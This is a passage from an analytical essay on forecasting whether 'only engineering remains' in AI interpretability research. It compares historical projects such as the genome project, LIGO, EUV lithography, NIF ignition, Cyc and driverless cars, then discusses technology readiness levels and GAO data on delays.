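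Whether the 1988 committee was right about the work ahead therefore depends on what counts as finishing the genome. Sequencing the gene-containing part was an engineering problem, and it was finished early. The complete sequence needed a new way of reading DNA and was finished 17 years after the original deadline. Forecasters could have disagreed for years about whether "the human genome" was finished by 2005 if they hadn't specified which of the two they meant.

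The missing 8% of the genome was the part that the sequencing method handled worst, not a random sample. If dictionary learning one day explains 92% of a model, the other 8% will probably also be the part it handles worst, so the gap would be more worrying for assurance than its size suggests.

### LIGO and the noise budget

Gravitational waves are ripples in space that general relativity predicts. A passing wave stretches space slightly in one direction and squeezes it in another. LIGO looks for this by sending laser light down two arms at right angles, each 4 kilometres long, and comparing their lengths. Its measure is strain, the change in length divided by the length:

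$$h = \frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

The first instrument was meant to detect a strain of about 10⁻²¹. Over 4 kilometres, that is a change in length of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly 1/400 the width of a proton.

The US National Science Foundation turned down LIGO's founders in 1984 and 1985. In 1989 they tried again with Vogt, Raab and colleagues' *Proposal to the NSF for initial LIGO*, a full construction plan that included a noise budget. A later LIGO planning document describes the projected sensitivity as a reasonable extrapolation from prototypes, side experiments and modelling, though one that would improve on the best detectors of the time by several orders of magnitude. An extrapolation that large looks alarming, but the noise budget made it believable.

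A noise budget is a list of everything that could disturb the measurement, with a physical model that predicts how large each disturbance will be at each frequency. Shaking of the ground matters most at low frequencies. Heat makes the mirrors and the wires that hold them vibrate. At high frequencies the main problem is that light arrives as separate photons at slightly random times. If the sources are independent of one another, their squares add:

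$$h_{\text{total}}(f) = \sqrt{h_{\text{ground}}(f)^2 + h_{\text{heat}}(f)^2 + h_{\text{photon}}(f)^2 + \dots}$$

Suppose that at some frequency the three sources have sizes 3, 4 and 12, which add in quadrature to 13. Halving the 4 reduces the total only to 12.5, while halving the 12 reduces it to 7.8. The engineers can therefore see where the effort should go before they build anything. They can also work out what to buy, because the models include quantities they control. Photon noise, for instance, falls with the square root of the laser power, so a laser four times as powerful halves it. Slides from LIGO (1997) list the values assumed for the first detectors, including a 5-watt laser and 10-kilogram mirrors.

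The engineers planned the upgrade from the same list. They designed a new isolation system to reduce ground noise, changed the mirrors and suspensions to reduce thermal noise, and chose a much more powerful laser to reduce photon noise. A more powerful laser pushes harder on the mirrors, which creates noise of its own, so they also made the mirrors heavier. The noise budget covered the side effects of these changes as well as the original sources of noise.

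This case shows the diagnosis test most clearly. Each shortfall has a cause, each cause has a predicted size and a remedy, and the sizes must add up to the total. Requiring them to add up guards against self-deception, because if the finished detector is noisier than the sum of the listed sources, the engineers know that something is missing from the list and how much noise is unexplained. A comparable budget for dictionary learning would start from a figure such as the 21% of the layer's contribution that Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 4,096 features did not preserve. Researchers would divide that 21% among named causes, predict how much each remedy should recover, and then check the predictions.

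LIGO's results on the other tests were mixed. Strain was an excellent measure, and no known law ruled out the target. But the prototypes had shown only that the technique worked at far lower sensitivity, and no instrument had detected a gravitational wave. LIGO also did poorly on the trend test, because the plan called for a large jump. A forecaster who simply counted passes would have been lukewarm about LIGO, even though there were unusually good reasons to be confident in it.

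Construction of LIGO began in 1994, according to IEEE's *Milestone Proposal:1972 Rainer Weiss's Invention of the Gravitational Wave Antenna*. The first instrument searched during the 2000s and detected nothing. This did not refute the noise budget, which predicted how small a signal the detector could register, not how strong the signals reaching Earth would be. Estimates of signal strength came from astrophysics and were very uncertain, and the physicists had thought a detection at this stage was no more than plausible. Whether LIGO would reach a strain of 10⁻²¹ was an engineering question, but whether it would detect a gravitational wave also depended on the strength of the signals.

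The LIGO team planned a second instrument well before the first had finished. In 1998 the National Science Foundation funded development of an upgrade that would make LIGO 10 to 100 times more sensitive (National Science Foundation, 1998). The strain from a given source is inversely proportional to its distance, so a tenfold gain in sensitivity lets the detector reach ten times as far and cover a thousand times the volume of space. Installation was to start as early as 2004 and take about five years. The improved detectors began operating in 2015, some six years after the earliest date the plan implied (Encyclopedia.pub), and detected their first gravitational wave that September.

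LIGO first detected gravitational waves 26 years after the proposal to build it, and by then it had become the largest project the National Science Foundation had ever funded. Until then, an outsider who judged LIGO by its detections would have seen no progress.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. Shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses 13.5-nanometre light, which the machines produce by firing lasers at droplets of tin. In 2006 the first prototype took more than 21 hours to expose a single wafer, according to *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moores Law*. Commercial production would need about 125 wafers an hour, some 2,600 times faster.

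The industry originally intended to start production around 2010, as van Gerven (2025) writes in *ASML's road to 1000-watt EUV source power*. In 2006 that plan would have passed the demonstration test, because the prototype could print a wafer, and the measure test, because nobody disputes a count of wafers per hour. No physical limit ruled it out. Diagnosis was only partly in place. Engineers knew that the speed depended heavily on the power of the light source, with a target of 250 watts for 125 wafers an hour. This was much less than LIGO's engineers knew about their detector, and it didn't show how long the repair would take. There was also no trend to project from, because there was only one very slow machine. The 2010 date assumed a thousandfold gain in about four years.

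The whole industry then watched source power. It was about 25 watts in 2012, according to the ERC Association's *EUV ERC Industry Partner Achieves Milestone in EUV Lithography*. In February 2013 the source maker Cymer reported sustained powers of 40 to 55 watts, which Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab* said was still too low for production. Yet Nanowerk (2014) reported in April of that year that the printing machines had only 10 to 15 watts available, when volume production needed at least 100 to 125. A test machine delivered to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had just broken down.

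The figures for 2013 and 2014 probably describe different things, which would explain why they look contradictory. Cymer was reporting what its newest source could do, while Nanowerk was describing the equipment that chipmakers could use. Progress looked steady in the announcements but stalled in the installed machines, whose performance was the better guide to when production would start. Interpretability forecasters should likewise track the best published result separately from what a safety team can routinely do.

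In 2014 the trend test would have given a misleadingly poor result. By July 2017 ASML, the Dutch company that makes the printing machines and had bought Cymer in 2013, had demonstrated 250 watts. Before the outcome was known, IEEE Spectrum's *EUV lithography is brightening up* reported that ASML expected EUV to enter volume production around 2018 and that TSMC was planning for about 2020. It also quoted the lithography expert Chris Mack, who warned that further delays might mean nobody would use EUV at all.

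After the power target was met, ASML turned to availability, the share of the time that a machine is in working order, according to New Electronics' *Power source problem solved for EUV*. Anthropic's phrase "next primary obstacle" would have described source power well in 2014, but it would have left out what came afterwards, as it does for interpretability. The first chips made with EUV in volume appeared in 2019, according to *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, slides by the ASML engineer Fomenkov (2019). That was about nine years later than the original plan, and within a year or so of both late forecasts.

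The delay was expensive, and *ASML Claims Major EUV Milestone*, a 2017 trade report, says the technology had cost far more than almost anyone would have predicted. Funding continued because much of the industry saw no solid alternative and chipmakers were willing to pay for the result. By mid-2017 they had 27 machines on order for €2.8 billion, or about €100 million each. If there had been a cheaper rival technology, the technical problem might have stayed unsolved, and outsiders might have concluded that it was fundamental. Source power has continued to rise since production began. In 2026 ASML announced a 1,000-watt source, which Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* links to a plan to process 330 wafers an hour by about 2030.

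### Why two of the three ran late

A forecaster who correctly identified all three projects as engineering problems would still have struggled to predict when they would finish. The genome project took about 0.8 times as long as planned, counting from its 1990 start. LIGO's upgrade took about 1.5 times as long as planned, counting from the 1998 award, and EUV took more than three times as long, counting from the 2006 prototype. Three cases are far too few to estimate a distribution, and the starting points are debatable, but the range is wide enough to show that official schedules can't be relied on to predict completion dates.

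Part of the difference is how the work could be divided. The genome centres could split up the chromosomes and work on them at the same time. Each finished stretch was immediately useful to someone, and managers were ready to reassign work if a centre fell behind. LIGO and EUV each needed one machine in which every part worked at once, so the slowest part to develop determined when the machine was ready. The genome project could also meet its goal while leaving the hardest regions for later, whereas ASML could not sell an EUV machine until it produced enough light. Competition also helped the genome project, because a private company, Celera Genomics, had set out in 1998 to sequence the genome first.

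Interpretability researchers can find and label features in parallel, so a schedule for discovery might resemble the genome project's. Monitoring and assurance are closer to EUV, since neither is ready for use until it meets its full standard. Even if assurance passed all five tests, forecasters should allow for a substantial chance that it arrives years later than its developers expect.

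## Past projects where the label failed or came too early

Four other projects had confident leaders and a plan for the remaining work, but they missed their dates by years or never reached their goal. Hindsight makes the warnings look more obvious than they were, so a fair test of an engineering claim uses only what people could have found out when they heard it.

### The National Ignition Campaign

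The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California is a stadium-sized laser. Its purpose is to make a peppercorn-sized capsule of hydrogen release more energy by nuclear fusion than the laser puts in. The 192 beams heat the inside of a small gold cylinder until it gives off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of the capsule, and the recoil drives the rest inwards at hundreds of kilometres a second. If the fuel gets hot and dense enough, helium nuclei from the first fusion reactions heat the fuel around them, and the reaction sustains itself. The measure of success is the target gain:

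$$G = \frac{E_{\text{fusion}}}{E_{\text{laser}}}$$

The National Ignition Campaign defined ignition as a gain of at least 1. In 2009, officials at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) said they would reach it by 30 September 2012. Science News' *Ignition Failed* quotes George Miller, then head of the laboratory, as saying at the facility's opening, "I think we'll get ignition relatively shortly after we turn the facility on." *Lasers zap fusion doubts at NIF* (Dacey, January 2010) reported that researchers expected to create the conditions for a sustained reaction by the end of 2010.

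Much of this confidence came from computer simulations. Each had more than a million lines of code and drew on well-tested theory and on measurements from hundreds of nuclear explosions. Many predicted that NIF would ignite its fuel comfortably.

Judged on what was known in 2009, the campaign clearly passed two of the five tests. Its measure was sound because gain was the goal itself, and no known law ruled out a gain of 1. Demonstration was partial, because fusion fuel had ignited in underground nuclear tests but never in a laboratory. There was no trend to project, since no earlier laser had even a hundredth of NIF's energy. LIGO's record in 1989 was much the same, but its diagnosis had justified confidence. NIF seemed strong on diagnosis too, because its physicists had a list of effects that could spoil an implosion, and the simulations predicted how large each would be.

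But LIGO's planners had extrapolated partly from prototypes and side experiments, while nobody had checked NIF's simulations under the conditions they were predicting. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (April 2010), an audit for the US Congress, pointed out that NIF had not yet run any experiments on how the capsule's surface would buckle under ignition-like conditions, which was one of the main dangers. Livermore had built an earlier laser, Nova, in 1984 to achieve ignition. Many simulations had predicted that it would succeed, but Science News reports that it never came close. Kirk Levedahl, who managed the ignition effort at the Department of Energy, later said everyone had known that the predictions for NIF went beyond the range they trusted.

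Outside reviewers had been less optimistic than the officials from the start. Hammer, Bildsten and colleagues (2005) judged in *NIF Ignition*, a review by the JASON group of scientific advisers, that early success in 2010 was possible but unlikely. They warned that small unfavourable changes in a few calculated numbers would be enough to prevent ignition at the laser energy planned for the first attempts.

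The laser worked very well, but the capsules warped as they collapsed, and shell material mixed into the fuel and cooled it. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall 2012) gives the sizes of some errors. The designers had assumed they could burn the shell down to 0.28 milligrams before mixing became a problem, but it set in at about 0.40 milligrams. Fusion output dropped when the implosion went faster than 300 kilometres a second, and the goal was 370. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so at 300 each gram of fuel carries about a third less energy than planned.

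The physicists adjusted their simulations in a way that made the missing physics hard to see. To make simulated capsules move like real ones, they multiplied the X-ray drive by an ad hoc correction of up to 60%, which varied during the shot. The corrected simulation matched the motion it was fitted to, but this did not make its other predictions right. According to Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go*, the best experiments produced only 20% of the predicted energy even after such adjustments. Shortly before the 2012 review, a better description of how the shell material behaves under pressure reduced the correction to about 20%, which showed that much of the original correction had compensated for an error about the material. Interpretability researchers run a similar risk when they include a dictionary's unexplained remainder as an error term, because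 the corrected version then matches the original model by construction.

The trend was misleading as well. With ten months to go, the campaign's progress score had risen fivefold since June, to 10% of what ignition needed. At that pace, the remaining tenfold increase would have taken about seven months. In July 2012 the score was still 10%. By then *Workshop on the Science of Fusion Ignition on NIF* (2012) was reporting hints of "new, unanticipated physics".

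After the deadline passed, a government official conceded to Physics Today that the schedule had depended on the simulations being a good guide (*NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition*, 2012). Nuclear News (2013) reported that a review published soon afterwards found too many uncertainties to predict whether NIF's approach would ever work. In 2016, according to the American Institute of Physics, the government planned only to determine by 2020 whether ignition was feasible at NIF.

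Ignition at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) proved feasible. On 5 December 2022, a shot with 2.05 megajoules of laser energy released 3.1 megajoules, a gain of 1.5. According to *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, 2024), the team had reduced instabilities, put less gas in the cylinder, replaced plastic shells with dense carbon ones, and narrowed the tube that fills the capsule from 5 micrometres to 2. Gain rose from 0.015 to 0.03 by 2017 and about 0.09 in early 2021, then jumped to 0.72 that August. The August shot counted as ignition by a different standard, that the fuel heats itself faster than it cools, so a forecasting question that didn't define "ignition" could have resolved in 2021 or 2022. In April 2025, NIF reached a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026).

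The 2009 claim was therefore about ten years early. NIF succeeded with the same basic approach, but only after its physicists found effects missing from their models, which no estimate of the remaining work could have included. The diagnosis test should have given warning, provided that a forecaster accepts a list of causes only when somebody has checked the predicted size of each cause's effect in conditions close to the target.

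### The Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram launched the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to build a biologically accurate simulation of the brain. Boston University's *Mind over matter* quotes him as saying that the project "may not be completed in our lifetime". In July 2009 he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain and that "we can do it in 10 years", according to Fildes's BBC report, *Artificial brain '10 years away'*.

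By 2009 his team had finished a proof of concept and simulated elements of a rat's brain. Supercomputers were getting faster every year, and no known law stood in the way. The rest could look like a matter of computing power and data collection, but only if the small simulation was right. The team had shown that it could run a simulation, but nobody had shown that the simulated tissue did what the real tissue does for the rat. There was also no agreed measure of how close a simulation was to a working brain. Without one, if a simulation had run smoothly but done nothing intelligent, the team would have had no way to tell which of thousands of biological details was at fault.

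In 2013 the European Union chose the Human Brain Project, which grew out of Markram's work, for a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion. In July 2014 more than 150 scientists signed an open letter to the European Commission, and hundreds more signed later. They objected that the project was too narrow, that its managers had cut back research on cognition, and that it ran a substantial risk of failing. A mediator largely agreed with the critics, and new leaders shifted the focus towards shared tools and data. Orbiter (2019) noted on the tenth anniversary of the talk that Markram had not succeeded. The project ended in September 2023, after spending about €600 million. It produced detailed brain atlases and a computing platform that neuroscientists use, but it did not simulate a human brain.

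The clearest warning, visible in 2009, was that the project had no measure of whether it was getting closer to a working brain. Each larger simulation therefore counted as progress whether or not it helped, which made the project hard to stop.

### A worm with a complete map and a chip with no secrets

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* suggests that the Human Brain Project would have failed even with a full wiring diagram of a human brain, which nobody has. White, Southgate and colleagues published the wiring of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986, in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, after tracing about 5,000 chemical connections through electron microscope images of very thin slices. Forty years later, nobody has been able to derive the worm's behaviour from the map.

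The map has still helped biologists work out particular circuits, such as the one that makes the worm back away from a touch. In interpretability terms, it helped with discovery. But the map doesn't show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. It also misses signals carried by chemicals that drift between unconnected neurons. When Randi, Sharma and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time for *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), the responses differed from what the wiring predicted.

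Interpretability researchers are better off here, because they know the sign and strength of every connection in a model, and no signals travel outside the wiring. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether such complete access would be enough. They simulated the 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the design behind the chip in an early Atari games console, and studied the processor as if it were a brain. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

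In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each affected one or two games, and some stopped only Donkey Kong. These transistors carry out simple operations such as adding, which one game needs and another doesn't, but a neuroscientist with similar results might conclude that they were specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although they have no particular role in brightness. The standard methods produced many orderly results, but none led to the account an engineer would give in terms of registers, a clock and instructions.

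It is debatable how far this result carries over to interpretability. A transistor is a poor unit of explanation in roughly the way a polysemantic neuron is, and dictionary learning is an attempt to find a better one. Jonas and Kording also ran only three programs, whereas a language model's owner can run billions of inputs. But their result is direct evidence against the idea that full access to a system and the ability to intervene anywhere in it make the remaining work routine. Only their prior knowledge of how the chip worked let them recognize that their methods had failed. Interpretability researchers can do the same check by testing their tools on networks they have built to work in a known way.

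### Cyc

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, an attempt to give computers common sense by typing it in. Many commercial AI programs at the time were collections of expert rules that broke down on anything their builders hadn't foreseen. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that this brittleness and the labour of entering knowledge were holding software back. Lenat had also written programs that would make discoveries on their own for a while and then "run out of steam", as Yuxi Liu's essay on the project puts it. He concluded that they lacked the everyday knowledge people take for granted. He expected that once staff had entered enough of it by hand, Cyc would learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments.

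In 1986, Lenat estimated that the work would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. A forecaster would like to see this kind of estimate from somebody who says that the remaining problem is labour.

Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that a "person-century of effort" had produced about a million hand-written axioms. That was four times his minimum estimate of the rules needed, for a tenth of his minimum estimate of the labour, although a rule and an axiom may not be quite the same unit. Cyc eventually grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years, according to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). Lenat's upper estimate of the labour was therefore almost exactly right, but the system never started to learn for itself in the way he had predicted, and Liu counts the project as a failure.

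Lenat thought programs were brittle because they had too little everyday knowledge, but he had not tested this on a small scale. Nobody had taken one narrow subject, entered everything a person knows about it, and shown that the program then began to learn by itself. The number of rules was easy to count, but it measured effort rather than progress toward the goal. A forecaster could have seen both weaknesses in 1986. Failing the demonstration test was the clearer warning, because the whole plan depended on a change in behaviour that no one had observed.

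Cyc did find some customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing after an organizational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. But language models acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge by learning to predict ordinary text, without anyone entering it as rules. Common sense in machines turned out to need a different method from entering rules by hand.

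### Driverless cars

In March 2015 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, discussed self-driving cars at a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia. Fortune (2015) quoted him as saying "I view it as a solved problem." A second Fortune report on the event has him saying that he *almost* viewed it as one, and that "we know what to do, and we'll be there in a few years". Qualifying words get lost in this kind of claim, as Olah's "primarily" did. CIO's *Elon Musk*, another report on the talk, said that if he was right, the industry need only wait for better chips and cameras.

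There was something to go on. In 2007 six cars with nobody at the wheel had finished a government contest in a mock city, and by 2015 several companies were testing on public roads with a person ready to take over. Crashes per mile was a measure that most people could accept, and no law of physics forbade a safe driverless car. But crashes per mile is slow to collect when the crashes that matter are rare. If deaths occur at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident of beating a given rate after a perfect record, a company needs

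$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the human rate on American roads, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. No company in 2015 had driven more than a small fraction of that distance, so nobody could have plotted a trend in the fatality rate, the measure that mattered most.

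The main weakness was diagnosis, because engineers could fix each failure they saw but had no list of the situations they had not yet seen. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. Investigators found that the software made no allowance for pedestrians outside crossings. In San Francisco in 2023, a car with a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, Cruise's parent company, later stopped funding the service.

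Waymo, Google's sister company, has come closest to what Musk described. It opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week. By June 2026 they had driven over 270 million miles without a driver, and Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers. An independent study of about 50 million of those miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026).

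Unusual situations still cause trouble for Waymo's driverless cars. On 5 November 2026 three of them drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway. Another tried to get round police cars holding back traffic. On 11 November the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company paused its freeway rides across the country. Waymo knew the cause of similar incidents in May, which had led to a restriction and a set of fixes, but the regulator found that the cars kept entering construction zones afterwards. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that the safety record is also hard to interpret because Waymo keeps changing the software. Anyone monitoring a language model that its developer updates every few months will have the same difficulty.

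Whether the 2015 claim failed depends on its scope. Building a taxi that drives itself in selected cities, with remote staff to help when it gets stuck, was an engineering problem that took several years longer than Musk implied. No car can yet drive everywhere without a driver, and CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) notes that Musk's dates for Tesla have been wrong for about a decade.

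### Which tests separate the projects

The table scores all seven projects on the evidence available at the date shown.

| Project | Demonstration | Measure | Trend | Diagnosis | No known bar | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome, 1988 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Mostly | Yes | Main goal early; full sequence in 2022 |
| LIGO, 1989 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Design sensitivity reached; first detection in 2015 |
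| EUV lithography, 2006 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | About nine years late |
| National Ignition Campaign, 2009 | Partly | Yes | No | Untested | Yes | About ten years late |
| Simulated human brain, 2009 | No | No | Computing power only | No | Yes | Not achieved |
| Cyc, 1986 | No | No | Rule count only | Untested | Yes | Not achieved |
| Driverless cars, 2015 | Partly | Yes, but slow | Too few miles | No | Yes | Years late, in chosen cities only |

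All seven projects pass the test for a known bar, so it doesn't distinguish between them. A project that failed it would be in serious trouble, but passing is weak evidence, because people seldom spend billions on something they know to be impossible. The trend test is little better. LIGO and EUV succeeded despite failing it, while the brain project and Cyc each had a rising curve for the wrong measure.

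Measure separates the projects that reached their goals late from the two that never did. NIF's physicists had an agreed number to reach, so they could see in 2012 how far short they were, and they could see the effect of each repair in the gain. Cyc and the brain project had no comparable measure, so their teams could work for decades without a result that showed they had to change course. Demonstration shows the same pattern less clearly, because LIGO and NIF get the same score.

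The two groups differ in how well the teams had diagnosed their obstacles. The genome, LIGO and EUV teams had at least a partial account of what limited them and had checked some of it by experiment. The other four had no such account or had one that nobody had tested. Seven cases chosen for being instructive can't show how strong the pattern is, and NIF's score depends on a strict reading of the test. A forecaster in 2009 who accepted the simulations as a diagnosis would have scored NIF the same as LIGO.

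## What readiness levels measure and what they leave out

Government agencies that fund large technical projects use technology readiness levels (TRLs) to judge how close a technology is to working. A TRL is a score from 1 to 9 for how much the technology's developers have demonstrated. It bears mainly on one of the five tests, demonstration, so a high score doesn't prove that only engineering remains. A forecaster needs a second score for how hard the remaining steps are.

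### The nine levels

Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, devised the first version of the scale in 1974. It had seven levels, which NASA did not formally define until 1989, according to the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The nine-level scale in the National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels* came later. Mankins's *Technology Readiness Levels* (1995) described all nine levels for NASA, with a different technology as the example at each level. The table instead follows one hypothetical technology, a new material for the solar panels of a Mars probe.

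| Level | What the developers have shown | Solar-panel example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Physicists measure how well the material turns light into current |
| 2 | A possible application | An engineer proposes it for the probe's panels but has tested nothing |
| 3 | The critical function works in a laboratory, as analysis predicted | A tiny sample reaches the predicted efficiency under a lamp |
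| 4 | The parts work together in a laboratory | Twenty cells and some improvised electronics deliver steady power on a bench |
| 5 | The parts work in realistic conditions | A section of panel, with a proper frame and power supply, works in a vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight |
| 6 | A prototype of the system works in realistic conditions | A scale model of the whole array unfolds and delivers power in a larger chamber |
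| 7 | A prototype works in the real setting | A nearly full-sized array works in space |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | The final panels, mounted on the probe, pass every test before launch |
| 9 | The finished system does its job | The panels power the probe on Mars |

A technology's readiness level rises as the object being tested and the test conditions get closer to those of real use. In the US Department of Energy's version of the scale, which GAO reprints, levels 4 to 6 are the transition from scientific research to engineering, and true engineering development begins at level 6. GAO also considers that from level 6 on, a technology depends on standard engineering practice and no longer on research funding.

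This gives "only engineering remains" a fairly precise official meaning, which is that somebody has already tested a prototype of the whole system in realistic conditions. Bricken and colleagues' 2023 work on a one-layer model was well short of that. The genome project probably would not have qualified in 1988 either, but its main goal turned out to need only better versions of known methods. An engineering claim made at a low readiness level is therefore a prediction about steps nobody has taken yet, and the low level doesn't refute it.

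The steps between readiness levels are not equal in size, so a technology at level 6 is not two thirds of the way to level 9. Mankins thought that reaching level 4 would probably cost several times as much as reaching level 3, and reaching level 5 several times as much as level 4, with level 8 typically the most expensive.

A readiness level also applies only to a technology in a particular setting. Mankins would not start a new engine at level 9 just because the rocket it was built for was already in service. GAO likewise warns that a technology that is mature in one environment may be less mature in another. An interpretability method that worked on last year's model would have to be tested again before it could be given the same level for a model with a different design.

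### How an assessment works

An independent team begins by listing the critical technologies. GAO defines a technology as critical if it is new or used for a new purpose, and the system can't meet its requirements on time and within budget without it.

The easiest way to make a readiness assessment look better is to leave a critical technology off the list. When the US Navy assessed its Columbia-class submarine in 2015, it did not count several technologies as critical, and GAO concluded that the assessment understated the technical risk. The US Army missed some of the critical technologies in its Crusader artillery system, partly because it had worked with them for so long. In interpretability, assessors are most likely to omit the labelling of features. Using language models to describe features is a new task, and every later step depends on it, but it can look like a solved problem because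 these models routinely describe text.

The team then asks for written evidence. Level 3 requires laboratory measurements compared with the predictions they were supposed to match. For level 5, the developers must explain how the test conditions differed from real use, and for level 7, they must provide results from a prototype in real use. The team also interviews the people who ran the tests and checks that the tests were fair. It asks for more evidence if there is too little, and can decline to give a score if the results are inconclusive.

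A group of technologies gets the lowest score among its members, because an average would hide a weak one. If a solar array's cells are at level 8 but the hinge that unfolds its panels is at level 3, the array is at level 3.

GAO recommends that agencies wait for level 7 before they start developing a product, or level 6 where testing in the real setting is impractical, as it often is in space. The experts GAO consulted said that scores stay useful for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes.

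People who rate a technology can still have an incentive to overstate its readiness. GAO mentions contractors who are too optimistic before a contract award, and anecdotal reports that managers influenced ratings because of budget or schedule pressure. An AI company that scores its own safety methods has similar reasons to overrate them.

### How well the scores predict delays and overruns

Projects that start with low scores tend to run late and over budget, although the comparisons are rough. In 1999 GAO looked at four products, and its 2020 guide reprints the results. The Comanche helicopter began with technologies at levels 3 to 5, and its costs grew by 101% and its schedule by 120%. An anti-armour weapon that began at levels 2 and 3 went 88% over budget and 62% over schedule. A Hughes satellite that began at level 6 and a Jaguar car that began at level 8 had no overruns. But the two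 products with overruns were military and the other two were commercial, so readiness may explain only part of the difference. GAO says that changes to Comanche's scope and funding also contributed to its overruns.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) covered 52 weapon programmes. Those that began with immature technologies had exceeded their first full estimate of development costs by 34.9% on average, compared with 4.8% for those that began with mature ones. GAO's 2007 report put the figures at 32.3% and 2.6%. These add less evidence than they seem to, because weapon programmes last for many years and the two samples probably overlap a great deal. Only 16% of the systems in the 2007 report had fully mature technology when development began, so the low averages may come from only a few programmes. Teams that choose unproven technology are also often attempting something ambitious, which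 could cause overruns by itself.

*Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) is a better source on delays. Using records from 28 NASA programmes, Dubos and his colleagues recorded each programme's readiness level at the start and calculated how far it overran its first estimated duration, as a percentage of that estimate. They also fitted a curve to the largest overrun at each level.

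| Level at the start | Average delay | Largest delay, from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | About 210% |
| 5 | 57% | About 120% |
| 6 | 20% | About 65% |
| 7 | 19% | About 40% |
| 8 | 7% | About 20% |

For the average delay they fitted

$$\text{delay} \approx 8.29\,e^{-0.56 \times \text{TRL}}$$

so each extra level at the start cuts the expected delay by about 43%. A delay of 210% means taking just over three times as long as planned, which is roughly what happened with EUV lithography. At every level, including level 4, at least one programme finished almost exactly on time.

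Dubos and colleagues used this to recommend schedule margins. A programme that starts at level 6 should add 43% to its schedule to keep the chance of missing its date to 20% or less. At level 4 the same formulas give about 130%. These margins assume that delays follow a bell curve, which 28 programmes are too few to confirm. The fitted curve accounts for 94% of the variation in the five averages, but individual programmes were scattered much more widely. Conrow (2011) later critically examined several of the paper's assertions, including those about the probability distributions, in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*.

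Two features of the data matter more for interpretability. Only finished programmes have a final duration, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often projects that start at level 4 never finish. Cyc, for example, would not appear in such a table. And none of the 28 programmes started below level 4, so no data support the curve at levels 1 to 3.

Dubos and colleagues also scored each programme by an average, weighted by cost and rounded down, instead of by its weakest part. If nine tenths of a budget goes to parts at level 9 and one tenth to a part at level 2, the average is 8.3, which rounds down to 8. Scoring by the weakest part, as GAO does, gives 2. The average may be reasonable for spacecraft, where expensive parts often determine the schedule, but it would be a poor choice for assurance, where one cheap step that doesn't work can make the rest worthless.

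Since 2018 the US Defense Department has put many weapon programmes on a fast track meant to take no more than five years. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 18 of the 40 programmes that joined by 2025 began with immature technologies. Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) adds that some were below level 3. (The 12 years in the headline is GAO's average time for major programmes to deliver a capability, not the length of the delay.) Nine programmes joined with several immature technologies each, and GAO found that they had made limited progress in maturing them. These programmes had ample funding, a deadline and a clear idea of what they wanted to build. Claims that only engineering remains in interpretability describe much the same position.

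High readiness scores don't guarantee smooth development either. In one group of eight defence programmes, six declared their technologies mature and later had significant delays and overruns.

### Scoring the difficulty of the next step

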